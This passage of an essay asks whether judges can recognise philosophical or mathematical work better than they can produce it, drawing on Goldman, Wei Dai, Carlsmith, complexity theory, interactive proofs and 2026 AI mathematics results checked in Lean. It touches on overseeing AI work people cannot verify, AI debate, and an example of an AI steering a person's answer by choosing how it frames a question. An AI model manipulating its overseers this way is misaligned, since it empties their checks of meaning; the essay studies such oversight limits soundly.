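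Adelstein's proposed survey of professional philosophers combines the second and third kinds of evidence. The survey would be informative if the philosophers had formed their opinions fairly independently, but many of them share teachers, reading lists and assumptions. Philosophical qualifications have a similar problem, since they mostly show that other philosophers were satisfied. Goldman himself says that qualifications ultimately rest on agreement with the people who award them. If those people judge well, a doctorate in philosophy is good evidence, but a novice on an island can't check whether they do.

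Evidence of bias is more useful to a novice. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can see why this matters without understanding cancer drugs, and she can similarly be wary of a philosopher whose career depends on one theory. But this only helps her decide whom to distrust, and many philosophers on both sides of a debate have careers that depend on their position. She would also find it very hard to detect a bias that nearly the whole profession shared.

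Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people could now work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer keeps getting such questions right, a novice who knows no astronomy can conclude that the astronomer has expertise. The astronomer can then vouch for other astronomers, which also makes qualifications and the number of experts who agree more useful as evidence.

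Novices can rarely check for themselves whether a philosopher was right. The verdict that the logical positivists were wrong came mostly from other philosophers, so a novice who uses it to judge the positivists' track record is trusting some philosophers to grade others. Without track records, the other kinds of evidence lose much of their support. Goldman calls his conclusion about novices in general "decidedly mixed", and the outlook is worse for novices in philosophy.

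Even using these kinds of evidence well takes some expertise. A novice may need to know a good deal of philosophy to tell whether a reply answers an objection or merely follows it, or whether two philosophers reached the same conclusion independently. So Goldman's methods can probably help her avoid obvious frauds, but they don't help her much in finding the best philosopher in a good department.

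### What the view predicts

In its strict form, the view predicts that r − c is about zero at every level of competence in fields without independent tests. A first-year student should be able to tell good first-year essays from bad ones, but she should do little better than chance at telling a great work of moral philosophy from a merely competent one with the names removed. A professor should have the same trouble with work above her own level. People should also get better at recognising good philosophy only as they get better at writing it. The view allows for a large gap in fields that do have independent tests.

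The experiments on logic problems give some evidence against the strict form, because people judged arguments better than they produced them, even with no way to check their answers. A defender can reply that logic problems are a poor guide to philosophy because they are short and have definite answers. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested a related idea, that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging performance on it, but they did not test it on philosophy. Experiments on philosophers' judgement are a more direct test.

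Nguyen's more moderate position implies instead that judges who start out roughly right could recognise work somewhat better than their own, while judges who start out badly wrong would confidently prefer worse work. The average gap between recognising and producing good work might then be close to zero across the two groups, even though hardly any individual judge had a gap that small. Philosophers who chose their own advisers should also disagree more over time, each with more experts who agree with her.

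## The view that recognition runs ahead only where there is an outside check

A runaway echo chamber can form only where no independent check would reveal a mistake. Most of the fields that make recognition look easy have such a check. Code crashes, bad phones break, and the weaker team usually loses. On a third view, this is why people in those fields can judge work that is far better than their own. On this view, the gap r − c is large where judges have an outside check and small or zero elsewhere.

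If this view is right, it undermines Adelstein's induction from other fields to philosophy. Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, concedes that answers to philosophical questions are "generally unverifiable", and calls this the biggest part of the challenge of getting AIs to do philosophy.

The experiments on logic problems are some evidence against the view, since participants judged arguments fairly well without an answer sheet. A defender can reply that the participants had something close to a formal check, because anyone can work out what would happen if the card showing 7 had a vowel on the back.

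Experience with an outside check can also help a judge when she can't use it on the work in front of her. A doctor who has compared hundreds of her diagnoses with blood tests may judge a new case accurately before the results come back. So the view allows that people can judge well without a check at hand, but implies that they will struggle if they have never had one to learn from.

### Bad hands and bad philosophy

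Forethought describes Wei Dai as a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency systems. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, he asked why image generators that made beautiful landscapes gave people six fingers or two thumbs. Good pictures of hands were scarce in the training data, and many of the hands that did appear were too small or blurred to help. He thinks philosophy has the same problem, because good examples are rare and a lot of what people call philosophy is unhelpful.

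Even so, he didn't expect hands to be very hard in the long run. Developers could always photograph more of them, and people understand hands well enough to build that knowledge into software. Above all, anyone can see when a hand is wrong, so developers quickly learn whether a fix has worked. He thinks philosophy has none of these advantages.

He was right about hands. Wei Dai later wrote that AI-generated hands had "gotten a lot better", but that the leading models of the time still could not count the fingers in a picture. When he tried a picture with eight fingers, three models answered ten and a fourth answered twelve. The models that draw pictures are often different from those that answer questions about them, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two abilities. But it suggests that AI got better at producing hands because people, rather than AI, could recognise good ones.

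Looking at a hand relies on the judge's own eyes, so it is not strictly an outside check. It comes close because anyone can count the fingers and nearly everyone will agree. The example therefore supports a slightly different claim, that recognition is easy where people can judge quickly, with little effort, and mostly agree.

John Wentworth suggested in the comments that the landscapes might be just as bad as the hands, and that people are less sensitive to flaws in landscapes. Wei Dai answered that a human artist who could paint such landscapes would at least get the number of fingers right. Wentworth accepted this, but pointed out that this test still measures a picture by how good it looks to people. His first suggestion makes the worry about philosophy worse, because a reader who finds nothing wrong with an argument may be like someone who admires a landscape without noticing that the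 shadows point the wrong way.

Wei Dai is also less certain than his analogy suggests. When a commenter distinguished between a shortage of well-organised examples and an inability to tell which examples are good, Wei Dai replied that he gives some credence to each explanation. If the problem is only a shortage, philosophers could fix it by sorting through a lot of philosophy. The third view depends on the more pessimistic explanation, under which they would often sort it wrongly.

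### Debates that may never end

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* gives some reasons for pessimism (metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how it works). Mathematicians can settle a debate by producing a proof, perhaps after a couple more rounds of finding and fixing flaws. Philosophers keep producing arguments, counterarguments and replies, and there may be no fixed number of rounds after which they can safely stop.

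He compares this to a kind of computer described by Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary program prints its answer and halts, but this machine can change what it has printed. It solves a problem if it eventually shows the right answer and never changes it again. Nothing on the screen indicates when this has happened, so an observer can't tell whether the current answer is final, even if it has stayed the same for years.

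Philosophers who held the traditional definition of knowledge in 1962 were in this position. They had a stable answer and could not have known that a three-page paper would overturn it the following year. The comparison makes accepting an answer look very difficult, because a judge never knows whether another objection is coming. It casts less doubt on ranking answers, since she can still say that today's answer has survived objections that yesterday's did not. The comparison may also understate how secure negative results are, since few philosophers expect anyone to show that justified true belief was sufficient for knowledge after all.

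Wei Dai also thinks people understand what they are doing much better in mathematics and science than in philosophy. Logicians can say exactly what makes a proof valid, and probability theory provides at least a partial account of how evidence supports a hypothesis. He thinks the account of science still has gaps, but nobody has an account even that good for philosophy. Logic doesn't provide one, because a valid argument can start from silly premises.

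This is a reply to anyone reassured by Williamson's view, since philosophy could share science's aims and methods and still lack an accepted way to settle disputes.

The plan to train an AI to recognise good philosophy and then have it search for more faces a further difficulty. Wei Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in response to past arguments. An AI might learn to copy philosophers' evaluations fairly easily, but it would be stuck with the standards they had at the time. A copy of the philosophers of 1962 would have approved the traditional definition of knowledge. Human readers of Gettier's paper changed their minds about that definition and learned to test later ones for lucky true beliefs. If recognition improves in this way, it depends on someone continuing to produce new philosophy.

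In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Wei Dai guesses from the record of comparable fields, such as the philosophy of mathematics, that solving metaphilosophy may take at least several decades. His 2026 interview with Forethought discussed whether AIs' philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

The third view gives a reason to expect a lag. Developers can run an AI's code and reward it when the code works, but they have no comparable test for its ethics. The easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train an AI to solve it, a principle that the AI researcher Jason Wei calls "verifier's law". Wei Dai, in *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, similarly thinks that AIs people can control but don't fully trust could help with the parts of the alignment problem that are easy to verify, but that people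 would struggle to trust their work on the confusing philosophical parts.

### Learning to recognise a secure cipher

Cryptographers have better outside checks than philosophers, yet learning to recognise good work may have been the hard part of their job too. AES is a standard method of encrypting data. Grassi, in a doctoral thesis that presents new attacks on weakened versions of AES, calls it probably the most used and most studied cipher of its type. Before anyone could design AES well, cryptographers had to discover what kinds of attack a cipher must withstand. By one rough guess, acquiring that knowledge took about ten times as much work as then using it to design AES.

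Leike compares the thousand hours spent writing a paper with the twelve spent reviewing it, but this leaves out the effort of learning what to look for. Reviewers can work quickly because they and their field have already done that learning. Authors rely on the same knowledge, so it doesn't follow that recognition is harder overall. But the learning may take much more effort in philosophy, where people still disagree about what to look for.

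Cryptographers also don't know that AES is secure. Grassi says they usually can't prove such ciphers secure, so they study possible attacks instead. They often begin with a weakened version. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles the data in ten rounds and has 2^128 possible keys. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* reports that the first attack on seven rounds to beat trying every key had a complexity of 2^116 and that a later one took 2^99 steps, then adds a new technique. Grassi's results on five rounds improved on a twenty-year-old result on four, so experts can examine a cipher for two decades and still miss something.

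Suppose someone discovered a quick and perfectly reliable test for secure ciphers. Provided that secure designs aren't extremely rare, she could then design one comparatively easily by testing one candidate after another until one passed. This would show that most of the difficulty had been in recognising a secure cipher.

A defender of the general claim can reply that following an attack is still much easier than inventing one, and that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one. The point about attacks is clearly correct. An attack either recovers the key or it doesn't, so it provides an outside check on the claim that a cipher is secure. But no such event shows that a cipher is secure, so cryptographers can be sure of their verdict only when they reject one.

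Philosophers have less evidence to judge by in both cases. A philosopher can often deny that an alleged counterexample to their theory is one, as a defender of "no false lemmas" can with the sheep in the field, but nobody can deny that an attacker has read the message.

### Three kinds of domain

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives a more general account of where evaluation is easy, sorting domains by how people judge the work in them.

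In some domains, the aim is to make a number go up or down. For example, developers can measure how well a language model predicts text from the internet, so someone who couldn't build either of two models can still see which has the lower error. In these domains, people can be far better at recognising good work than at producing it, at least if the number measures what people care about.

Most of biology and physics belongs to what Carlsmith calls normal science. Scientists ask whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret it and what to try next, and they can't answer these questions with a single number. But Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of evaluating such work, and he credits this to experiments and to formal methods such as mathematics. Evaluation seems harder to him where these are weaker. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, economists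 often can't run controlled experiments, and physicists struggle to settle theoretical disputes that yield no testable predictions.

Finally, there is conceptual research, which includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate. People think and argue about a question and come to a view, but never see the answer. He believes that thinking provides some signal, and that philosophy and ethics have made progress. But he considers the human record of evaluating conceptual work "pretty weak", because disagreement in these areas is so widespread and persistent.

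The pattern within the sciences is good evidence for the third view. If evaluation gets harder as experiments get scarcer, the experiments probably help people evaluate. However, Carlsmith is reporting his impressions, and he doesn't measure how often people in each field judge correctly. Persistent disagreement is strong evidence that philosophers are bad at finding true conclusions, and much weaker evidence that they are bad at ranking arguments. Two philosophers who disagree about free will can't both be right, but they may still agree about which papers on it are the best.

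Carlsmith also distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. A judge may know less about how an AI works than about how a colleague works, and so have to rely more on the text. He is also not confident that helpers would make up for a judge's lack of skill. He thinks a huge team of people paid to do small tasks online would be poorly placed to assess new work in string theory, even if someone divided up the job and AIs debated the issues in front of them. If so, critics could help a judge, as Leike hopes, only as far as the judge can understand their criticism.

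### Why philosophy may be harder to judge than forecasting

Forecasting is also conceptual in Carlsmith's sense, because the judge has to assess a forecast before the events happen. But Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that philosophy may be even harder to evaluate. A forecaster who predicts what the world will be like in thirty years has probably also made predictions about next month, which judges can grade. They can also grade forecasts that people made long ago. Philosophy, and especially ethics, never provides outcomes to grade against. Judges can see how opinion has changed and where philosophers have come to agree, but they can't check in the same way whether the agreement is correct.

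Carlsmith still sees a role for human judges. He thinks developers should work on using the "generation vs. evaluation gap", among other things, by drawing on the best human judges' ability to assess philosophical reasoning even where no human could have produced it. So he assumes that recognition runs at least somewhat ahead in philosophy, which the strict form of the third view denies. But he presents using the gap as a goal. He doesn't estimate how large it is for the best judges, and he wants AI assistance to take evaluation further than they could alone.

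He also takes seriously the possibility that some philosophical questions have no objectively right answer. For instance, there may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practices to the use of pigs in medical experiments. People may care about extending them in a way they would endorse on reflection, whether or not other rational beings would do the same.

Human judges could still go wrong even if the standard were their own, because a person can easily be wrong about what she would endorse after more thought. Carlsmith imagines an AI that has to decide whether a way of influencing someone counts as manipulation. The AI could ask her, but it might know that she would say yes if it described the case one way and no if it described it another way. Her answer would then be no check on the AI, because the AI would have determined it by choosing the description.

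### When the right answer wins over a group

Sometimes one person who has the right answer can convince everyone else. The psychologists Laughlin and Ellis (1986), who studied groups working on mathematical problems, proposed four conditions for a group to be able to demonstrate an answer in this way:

1. The group agrees on a system of concepts for the problem.
2. There is enough information to solve it within that system.
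3. Members who are wrong know enough to recognise the right answer when someone proposes it.
4. Members who are right have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it to the others.

The card problem easily meets these conditions for most adults. A moral argument about pigs is a harder test. Suppose a philosopher argues that it would be wrong to perform a painful experiment on a human with the mental abilities of a pig, that a difference in species alone can't make the experiment permissible, and that it is therefore wrong to perform it on a pig.

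Her colleagues have only part of the system they need. They share enough logic to agree that the conclusion follows, but they may not agree on how much weight to give their intuition about the human being, or on whether moral claims can be true at all.

Philosophers also lack some information. Scientists can tell them a good deal about how pigs behave when hurt. But if two philosophers know all of that and still disagree about whether species matters in itself, neither can name a fact that would settle the question.

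The condition about recognising the right answer does not help a defender of recognition, because it assumes the ability in dispute. But it does explain why demonstrating an answer takes listeners with some competence of their own, as well as a good speaker.

Philosophers often have plenty of ability and motivation to demonstrate the answer, but they may not have enough time. An opponent can always reject a premise, the philosopher can always defend it, and on Wei Dai's account the exchange may never end.

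Gettier's argument does much better. Readers already agreed on the three conditions for knowledge, the story contains nearly all the information they need, and the demonstration takes a few minutes. This suggests the third view should be about individual questions, not whole fields. Philosophers may recognise a successful counterexample almost as reliably as people recognise the answer to the card problem, but be very poor judges of a complete theory of ethics.

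### Testing ways of reasoning on other questions

Carl Shulman, who works on the long-term effects of AI, has proposed an indirect way to give philosophy an outside check. Developers would test different ways of reasoning on questions with checkable answers, keep the ones that do best, and apply them to questions that nobody can check. The AI would then have a track record on the checkable questions, though its philosophy would still be unchecked. Carlsmith similarly suggests that good philosophy may partly consist of borrowing habits, such as preferring simpler theories, that have worked in more objective fields.

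Suppose developers ask two AIs a thousand questions about past events that neither has any record of. The AI that readily changes its mind when the evidence is against it gets 800 right, while the one that tends to defend its first guess gets 650. Stubbornness is also a fault in ethics, so it seems reasonable to trust the flexible AI more on ethical questions too.

Now suppose the developers build a copy of the flexible AI that gives no weight to moral intuitions. The copy also gets 800 right, since moral intuitions don't help predict elections or chemical reactions. The two AIs would give very different advice about pigs, but their equal scores give us no reason to prefer either one.

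The usual objection to Shulman's proposal is that the right methods may differ between questions that have an outside check and questions that don't, in which case the test could even favour the wrong AI. A forecaster should ignore hunches that have no record of success. Moral intuitions have no such record, so an AI that applied the same rule to ethics would ignore all of them. Some philosophers would welcome that result, but an AI's success at forecasting isn't evidence that they are right.

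A defender can answer that the methods for checkable questions and for philosophy still overlap a great deal. An AI that contradicts itself, overlooks alternatives or believes whatever suits it will probably do badly at both. Selecting on checkable questions would remove many bad reasoners, even if it couldn't pick out the best of those that remained.

According to Forethought's summary, Adelstein's interview with Fin Moorhouse covered a scheme that might help with questions that have no outside check. The scheme is to train AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or sets of principles for forming beliefs, and see whether they converge. If AIs with very different principles all did well on checkable questions and then reached the same conclusions about ethics, people would have less need to know which principles were right.

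However, Goldman's point about counting experts applies here, because AIs that learned from the same books might make the same mistakes. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* had similarly suggested building a series of better models of philosophical reasoning and gaining confidence if they kept agreeing with one another and with careful human reasoning. Wei Dai replied that people could easily miss an error because they didn't know to test for it. All the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody had yet thought of.

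## Does the gap hold in mathematics?

Most people would probably pick mathematics first to show that we can recognise good reasoning we couldn't produce. Anyone who has followed Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes has recognised good reasoning that they almost certainly could not have found. But mathematicians also have the strictest outside check of any field, because a computer can check a proof line by line if someone writes it out in enough detail. Philosophers have no similar check, so Adelstein's induction depends on the part of the gap that would remain in mathematics without one.

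### Finding factors and checking them

Computer scientists have a precise version of the claim that checking is easier than finding. Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to make 8,051. The obvious method is to divide by each prime in turn, which succeeds on the 23rd attempt, with 83. But someone given the answer, 83 × 97, can check it with one multiplication.

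The difference in work grows quickly as the factors get longer. If each factor has 300 digits, multiplying them by the method children learn at school takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer can do almost instantly. Recovering the factors from the product by trying every possible divisor would take about 10^300 attempts. Mathematicians know far better methods, but no published method would let an ordinary computer factor the product in a reasonable time.

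A method counts as fast here if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve fast. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check fast. Deciding whether a number has a factor greater than 1 and below a given limit is in NP. For 8,051 and a limit of 90, the proof is 83. Everything in P is also in NP, since a computer that can solve a problem fast can confirm a "yes" without a proof.

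The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same. If they are, a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most experts believe the classes are different, but The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the question as unsolved in late November. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported rumours of unpublished AI results in this area. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns calculations made up of additions and multiplications. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out that proving this conjecture does not automatically prove P ≠ NP.

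A proof of P ≠ NP would show only that some problems in NP have no fast solution, and factoring might not be one of them. So the most familiar example of checking being easier than finding still depends on the assumption that factoring is hard, which nobody has publicly proved.

### What NP leaves out

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth argues that people draw the wrong lesson from P and NP. Computer scientists define NP as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so concluding from NP that checking is generally easy is like measuring professional basketball players and concluding that people are generally tall.

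His counterexample is about computer programs, some of which eventually halt while others run forever. It is trivial to write a program that halts, for example by having it print "hello" and stop. But no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts. Alan Turing's famous argument for this is roughly as follows:

1. Suppose there were a program H that could always tell whether any given program halts.
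2. Someone could then write a program D that asks H about D itself and does the opposite. If H answers that D halts, D runs forever, and if H answers that D runs forever, D halts.
3. So whatever H answers about D is wrong.
4. So there is no such program as H.

Several commenters replied that a judge does not have to deal with every possible program. If she asks for a program that halts and gets one she can't understand, she can reject it and ask for a clearer one or a proof that it halts. This seems like good advice for someone delegating work, but it has the same drawback as Leike's rule of rejecting work that comes without evidence, because she will also reject good programs that are too hard for her to understand.

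Another commenter's example shows that checking can be harder than producing, even in simple arithmetic. Suppose Priya multiplies 83 by 97 to get 8,051, and Tom has to confirm that 8,051 is the product of exactly two primes. Tom's job is harder because he has to find the factors, but it becomes easy if Priya tells him what they are. So whether a claim is easy to check may depend mostly on what its author supplies with it.

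The same thing happens with probability distributions. One task is to produce random outputs with the right frequencies, and the other is to calculate how likely a given output is. In 1994, Michael Kearns and colleagues described a case where the first task is feasible and the second is not. Moni Naor described the reverse in 1996, so neither task is harder in general.

One commenter did defend a general result. For a fixed yes-or-no question, checking an answer never has to be harder than finding it, provided the checker may count anything as a proof as long as it never leads her to a wrong answer. This is because she can ignore what the author wrote and work out the answer by the author's own method. So r − c is not negative for such questions, but the argument assumes a judge who could have done the work herself, and Adelstein needs judges who couldn't.

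Wentworth argues that checking gets hard when the judge has to rule out every possible problem, especially if someone is trying to fool her. He says reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If missing an error carried a death sentence, he says, hardly anyone would think themselves competent to review. The commenter who had suggested sending programs back replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty. That is a fair reply to the claim that checking is harder than writing, but it doesn't show that reviewers are any more reliable.

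They also disagreed about whether critics solve the problem. The commenter asked for an example of a software weakness that people would struggle to recognise even after someone pointed it out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples if they existed, so not having seen any is weak evidence. The commenter answered that software allows a test, because someone who claims to have found a weakness can prove it by attacking the system. This is a good answer about software, but it relies on an outside check. The commenter had also looked at some entries in a contest for writing code with hidden malicious behaviour, and thought laypeople could see the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

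### Convincing a weak checker

A judge can do much better if she is allowed to question the author. Suppose Ravi is colour-blind, and Lena tells him that two balls, which look identical to him, are different colours. Ravi puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks Lena whether he swapped them. They repeat this twenty times. If the balls are identical, Lena can only guess, and her chance of being right every time is about one in a million. If she gets all twenty right, Ravi has excellent evidence that the balls differ, even though he can't see the difference himself.

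Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. Around 1990, Adi Shamir completed the proof of a theorem about interactive proofs, IP = PSPACE. It concerns a checker who has limited time but can toss coins, and a prover who has unlimited ability but may be lying. By questioning the prover, the checker can settle any problem that a computer could solve with limited memory, however long the computer would take, with only a tiny chance of error. The limits on time and memory are again fixed powers of the length of the input. These problems include working out who would win certain board games on a large board if both sides played perfectly. Most researchers believe that the checker could not solve the hardest of these problems alone.

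The method turns the prover's claim into an equation between polynomials, which are expressions such as x³ + 2x. Two different polynomials of degree d can be equal for at most d values of x. So if the prover asserts a false equation of degree 10, and the checker tests it at a value picked at random from a million, the chance of missing the lie is at most one in 100,000. The checker can't calculate both sides of the equation himself, so he has to ask the prover about them. A prover who has lied will then almost certainly have to lie again, about a slightly simpler equation, to stay consistent. After enough rounds, the claim is simple enough for the checker to calculate himself and catch the lie.

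This is probably the best theoretical support for the view that judges can assess work far above their own level, because the checker's ability stays fixed however capable the prover is. It also helped inspire proposals to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

But the method works only for claims that someone can state exactly in symbols, and only if the checker can verify the last claim by calculation, which is rarely possible in philosophical disputes.

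### Mathematicians checking by eye

This theory doesn't show how well mathematicians judge proofs by reading them. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. He coloured every region except one. If that region's neighbours already used all four colours, he freed one by picking two colours and swapping them along a connected chain of regions. When the last region had five neighbours, he sometimes had to make two swaps. Each swap worked on its own, but the first could alter the chain that the second relied on.

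Mathematicians accepted Kempe's proof for eleven years. In 1890, Percy Heawood published a map on which the two swaps together fail. Kempe's readers only had to follow his steps, which is supposed to be easier than devising them, but they missed the faulty one. Nobody else saw the problem until Heawood found the right map, and then even Kempe agreed. This case supports the claim that it is easier to recognise a good objection than to find one, but counts against the claim that careful readers can safely accept an argument when nobody has found a good objection to it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with the help of a computer in 1976, so Kempe's readers had accepted a faulty argument for a true conclusion.

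The history of the Kepler conjecture is more encouraging. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that combined a long text with a huge number of computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of referees, who reported after years of work that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of it. Hales responded by leading a project to write out the whole proof in a form that a computer could check, which succeeded in 2014. The referees' unaided judgement turned out to be right, and they had also recognised its limits.

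Experts can also disagree about whether a proof is correct. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki released several hundred pages of papers in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of three numbers when two of them add up to the third. In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix wrote that one crucial step had a gap that small changes could not repair. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory. A journal that he edited published the papers in 2021, though he took no part in the decision. Many number theorists remained unconvinced.

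This looks a lot like a philosophical dispute. Very able judges read the same argument for years and came to opposite conclusions, and each side thought the other had missed the point. But everyone could agree that a complete formal proof would settle the dispute by showing that the step works.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

AI has recently produced a great deal of mathematics that mathematicians could not have produced themselves. In February 2026, OpenAI released its attempts at ten research-level problems that experts had set as a challenge. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In August, according to Quartz (2026), OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least a decade. This time it included a complete formal proof of each solution in Lean, a programming language that lets a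 computer check each step.

In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, far more than anyone could read. They claimed progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that "many" of the proofs have formal versions in Lean and that more will follow. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a formal version. In notes quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warns that some of the results without one "could have issues".

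Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI revised another fourteen to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Those seventeen make up about 2% of the manuscripts, but the overall error rate is unknown because hardly anyone had had time to read the rest.

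Reports appear to differ on who found the sign error. Infobae, relying on *Scientific American*, credits outside experts, which would be a small success for human readers. But Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it discovered the problems in an internal audit.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of OpenAI's results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He worries mainly about those without a formal version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Without the rest, nobody outside the company can tell how often the model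 produces a convincing proof that is wrong.

Some experts' reactions suggest the opposite mistake, rejecting good work. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The colleague said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". The same mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about the results, and it called at least one of the most prominent "a serious hallucination".

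Nobody has shown that these particular papers are correct, so these reactions may have been accurate. But if most of the results are correct, as Sutherland expects, good mathematicians reading by eye would have rejected some correct and important work. Part of the problem is bad writing, which OpenAI says it will improve. But judges who can recognise good work only when it is explained well depend on the author being able and willing to explain it.

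### What formal checks leave to people

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, and it has important consequences for the prime numbers. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean long. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that no human could check that much, but that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

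People can trust the checker without understanding the proof because Lean's kernel, the part that does the checking, is small and applies only basic logical rules. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. But in July 2026, a fault in the kernel led Lean to accept a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, as IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026) reports. Ramana Kumar, who had posted the disproof, noticed that the same trick could prove any statement, and Lean's developers fixed the fault within days.

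A more important limit is that Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement it is given, not whether that statement means what people think it means. Anthropic published its proof of VP ≠ VNP with the warning that "No human mathematician has checked the proof" (quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*). The company added that the formal check does not guarantee that the formal statements capture everything the paper claims.

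Mismatches like this have already happened. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen, of the University of Cambridge, found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but differently from the paper. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, the formal check doesn't establish whether the paper's proof works.

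The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is about whether OpenAI proved the right statement. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense, which is part of another famous prize problem. Peter Woit, of Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem specifically excludes the weak kind of existence OpenAI proved, unless the proof also establishes certain further properties, which he thinks it does not. The physicists OpenAI asked to assess the work had released the Lean code with a validation, and Woit writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that their assessments of this part mainly check that the code agrees with the claims in ordinary language.

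Woit is a harsh critic of the whole project, so he isn't neutral, but running the code again can't answer his objection. Someone has to decide whether a formal definition captures what people meant by a word, as Gettier's readers had to do with "knowledge". Formal checks have therefore left mathematicians with much less to judge unaided, but the judgement that remains looks more like philosophy than checking a proof does.

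In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which can certify that a result holds, from an intelligible proof, which mathematicians can understand and build on. By their standard, even a correctly stated formal proof does not really solve a problem if nobody understands it. Even if one rejects this standard, someone who accepted the Riemann Hypothesis because Lean had verified a proof would learn that it is true without getting better at judging proofs.

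### How much of the gap comes from formal checks

Nobody has measured the gap in mathematics, so any estimate is rough. For short arguments, unaided judgement probably accounts for most of it. Students can follow Euclid without a computer, and Kempe could see that Heawood's map exposed a flaw in his proof. For proofs of several hundred pages, unaided judgement has had mixed results. The referees of the Kepler conjecture judged well but could not finish checking the proof, and the experts on Mochizuki's proof could not agree on whether it was correct. For the longest AI proofs, the formal check accounts for essentially all of the gap, because without it nobody could tell whether a 17-million-line proof was correct.

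OpenAI's manuscripts could provide a better and fairly direct estimate of how well experts can judge work they could not have produced. Mathematicians could record their opinions of the papers that have no formal version yet, and someone could compare those opinions with the outcomes of later attempts to formalise the papers. The comparison would have to include failed attempts, since a false result will never get a formal proof.

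For now, the mathematical evidence supports Adelstein less than it first seems to. The largest gap depends on a check that philosophers don't have. The smaller gap, for short arguments and for objections that someone else has found, might carry over to philosophy. But it may be even smaller there, because mathematicians mostly agree about which axioms to start from, while philosophers often disagree about the premises.

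## Does the gap hold in science?

Scientists can rarely prove their claims as mathematicians do, but they can test them. Suppose a team reports that a new drug lowers blood pressure. A reviewer can ask whether the trial was large enough and whether the conclusion follows from the figures. Ten years later, she can also ask whether other teams got the same result and whether the drug works for her own patients. Her later verdict will usually be more reliable, and someone who couldn't follow the original paper could reach it too.

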